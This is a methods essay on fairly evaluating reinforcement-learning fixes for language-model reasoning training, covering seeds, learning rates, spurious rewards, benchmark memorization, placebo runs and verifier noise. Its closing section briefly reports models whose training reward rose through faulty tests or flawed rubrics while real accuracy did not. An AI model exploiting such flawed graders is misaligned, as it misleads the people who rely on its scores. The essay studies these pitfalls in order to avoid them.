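If dynamic sampling generates 1.8 times as many answers per step, a fair comparison for its 500-step run is a GRPO run of 900 steps, or one with a batch 1.8 times as large. Training also involves work other than generating answers, so the trainer should also compare results after equal time. JURY-RL's proof checks can add 200 seconds to a 100-second step, during which a run without them could take two more steps. Timings are comparable only on the same hardware and code. For 500 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues report 2.5 hours in one place and 3.9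 in another.

Each normalizer also needs its own learning rate, because removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation at least halves the expected update in groups of eight. A reasonable search tries at least three learning rates per method, centered about twice as high for the version without the division. If the run has a KL penalty, multiplying the advantages is better than raising the learning rate, which would also enlarge the penalty's updates. Every method should get the same number of tries, judged on problems outside the final test. He et al. used a learning rate of 0.000001 throughout, for models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so a better-tuned GRPO might have closed part of the gap to AVSPO, their virtual-reward method.

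A single run can be misleading. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo-2 16 separate times from the same checkpoint, using stored answers with random rewards. In the best run, the score on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across all runs was only 4.5 points.

Ordinary GRPO varies less, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across seeds on MATH-500 in experiments by He and colleagues. If both methods vary that much, the difference between their mean scores must exceed about 3.2 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level with three seeds per method, or 2.0 points with five. For a one-point difference to be significant, each method would need about 17 seeds.

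### A baseline below the untrained model

He et al. report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.7% on GSM8K after training with AVSPO, compared with 65.3% with GRPO. But the same model scored 86.3% before any training, so its score fell by almost 17 points with AVSPO and 21 points with GRPO.

| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, GRPO | GSM8K, AVSPO | MATH-500, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.1% | 35.2% | 44.8% | 24.6% |
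| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.3% | 52.6% | 61.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.5% | 68.7% | 75.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.2% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80.2% | 49.8% | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 86.3% | 65.3% | 69.7% | 65.0% |

Over five seeds with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AVSPO beat GRPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K, a statistically significant difference. But models trained with either method still scored more than 20 points lower than the model did before training.

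Ties are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in scores. The paper tests five training methods on six models, and 29 of the 30 trained models scored below their starting point on GSM8K. Two of the methods reward the model's own confidence instead of correct answers. A drop this widespread suggests a cause common to the runs, either in training or in evaluation.

The scores suggest an evaluation problem. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored nine points higher on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are much easier. It is more likely that the grader missed correct GSM8K answers, perhaps because they were not in the expected format, than that the model found grade-school problems harder. He and colleagues also scored each untrained model with the better of two prompts. They mention no such choice for the trained models, and if they made none, the comparison favors the untrained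 ones.

The training setup could also have contributed, because the models trained on 500 MATH problems with no KL penalty to limit drift. The 1,024-token limit on answers should rarely cut off a grade-school solution. Scoring the trained models with both prompts and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would show how much of the fall comes from worse reasoning and how much from formatting. If formatting is the cause, some of AVSPO's lead on GSM8K may come from better formatting instead of better reasoning.

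### Random rewards that raised scores

Comparing a fix with an untrained baseline is not enough to show that it worked, because training can raise a score even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including random ones. The first version of the paper reports these gains on MATH-500.

| What the reward favored | Gain in points |
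|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Random rewards give every answer an expected advantage of zero, so the first update on a batch has no expected direction. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping creates one in later updates. With a clipping width of 0.2, a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% gets only downward pushes, and one whose probability has fallen by more than 20% gets only upward pushes. But a token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so clipping can limit it to upward pushes but never to downward ones. Over many updates, this favors whatever the model already tends to do. For example, Qwen2.5-Math already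 tended to reason in computer code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the importance of this clipping bias. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

Part of the measured gain may also come from underestimating the untrained model's score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that this score may be 64.3% rather than 49.4%. If the trained models' scores stayed the same, the gain would fall to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones. Random rewards would then produce less than half the gain from correct rewards, instead of about three quarters. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a meaningless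 prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the untrained scores in several such papers with official or standardized ones, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench. When Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

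However, memorization cannot explain every case. Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems, and random rewards raised one OLMo-2 checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

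In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and the required answer format. The best of 32 runs improved its score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model cannot have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so it probably learned to use abilities it already had, for instance by following the requested format more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be this superficial.

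### What this means for fixes tested on Qwen2.5

The evidence on ties relies heavily on Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed studies of errors in automatic rewards, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used Qwen. All of He and colleagues' models, including the one for code, are from the Qwen2.5 family.

A fix can still be compared with GRPO despite this. Both runs start from the same model, so the gain from adapting to the prompt and answer format cancels if both have fully adapted. The comparison can mislead if GRPO is still adapting when the run ends. A fix that gets updates from groups with tied rewards could then score higher because it adapted sooner, without teaching the model any more mathematics.

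Shao and colleagues' gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B imply final MATH-500 scores of about 71% with random rewards and 78% with correct ones. For the same model, the GRPO run by He and colleagues reached 65.0% with correct rewards, and AVSPO reached 74.1%. The setups differ too much to rank the results directly, but the GRPO baseline apparently had a lot of room for easy improvement.

Testing the fix on a second model family and on a benchmark newer than the model would help. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 is not enough, since Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3. Their partial-question test, which checks whether a model can complete a question exactly when given only part of it, is easy to run on any benchmark. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8% of MATH-500 questions exactly, but only 5% of LiveMathBench questions.

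### Choosing a placebo

A useful placebo makes updates as large as the fix's but unrelated to answer quality. For a method that ranks or rescales answers, the trainer can shuffle the advantages among the answers in each group. Shuffling has no effect on AVSPO in silent groups, where every answer gets the same advantage, so its placebo should choose the sign of that advantage at random for each group.

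In the test of random virtual rewards by He and colleagues, an all-wrong group gets negative advantages whatever positive values the virtual rewards take, so the updates still push against wrong answers. The test is therefore not a placebo in this sense, and its 3.5-point gain over GRPO doesn't show that random updates help.

The placebo must use the same clipping limits and the same number of updates per batch as the fix. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, with random rewards, tightening the lower clipping limit made the model's output more varied and tightening the upper limit made it less varied. So a fix that also changes the clipping could affect diversity even if its reward were useless.

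Choosing a checkpoint by its validation accuracy can introduce information about correctness into a run trained on random rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no such information, provided that no training decision depends on the verifier. Saving the most accurate checkpoint breaks that condition, because it selects the point where chance raised accuracy the most. The trainer should therefore compare final checkpoints or fix the stopping step in advance.

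Placebo results differ by task, so a result from one task cannot replace a new placebo run on another. Random rewards produced most of GRPO's small gain in the VeriLogic experiments, but noise of equal variance cut success by more than half in the Dark Room experiments.

### Fewer silent groups can mean less learning

Adding any continuous noise to the rewards, as ReDit does, breaks every exact tie and brings the silent share to zero without adding information about the answers. Errors in a right-or-wrong verifier have a similar effect. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability $f_+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $f_-$, independently for each answer. If the true solve rate is $p$, the observed rate is

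$$\tilde p = f_+ + (1-f_+-f_-)\,p$$

If the true solve rate is 5% and the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, the observed solve rate is 14%. In groups of eight, these errors reduce the share of groups whose rewards are all tied from 66% to 30%, so more than twice as many groups contribute to the update.

The expected update nevertheless shrinks by 28%, because the gradient of the observed rate is only $1-f_+-f_-=0.8$ times the gradient of the true rate, and GRPO's difficulty weight falls from 2.47 to 2.23. The additional mixed groups also raise the update's random error by about 44%, if the answers' gradients vary equally widely in every mixed group. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore halves, even though the silent share looks much better.

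*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in GRPO with a KL penalty, random verifier errors keep the spread of rewards above zero when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. But these errors also weaken the learning signal and lower the solve rate at which training settles.

The silent share can also rise when training is working, because more groups become entirely correct. To make the share comparable, the trainer should compute it from the original main score, before adding noise, virtual rewards or side rewards. The sampling temperature and group size should also match, because both affect the share.

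### What to report besides accuracy

The shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups should be in separate columns, because a fix that turns all-wrong groups into mixed ones may be helping the model solve new problems, while one that turns all-correct groups into mixed ones may be causing mistakes. The share of response pairs within a group that have tied rewards remains comparable when a fix changes the group size.

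Each reward component needs its own curve because the total can rise while correctness falls. Pass@k can show whether a model has improved its single-attempt accuracy but now solves a narrower range of problems. Counting the problems it has started and stopped solving reveals changes that averages hide. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own judgments in which pass@1 held steady or improved, even though the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and started solving only 0.7%.

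The final measure should test the intended task with a grader that was not used in training. In one coding study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on better tests hardly changed. In another study, a strong judge scored answers against a rubric during training, but judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A finer rubric would break more ties, but it would not help if its criteria rewarded the wrong qualities.
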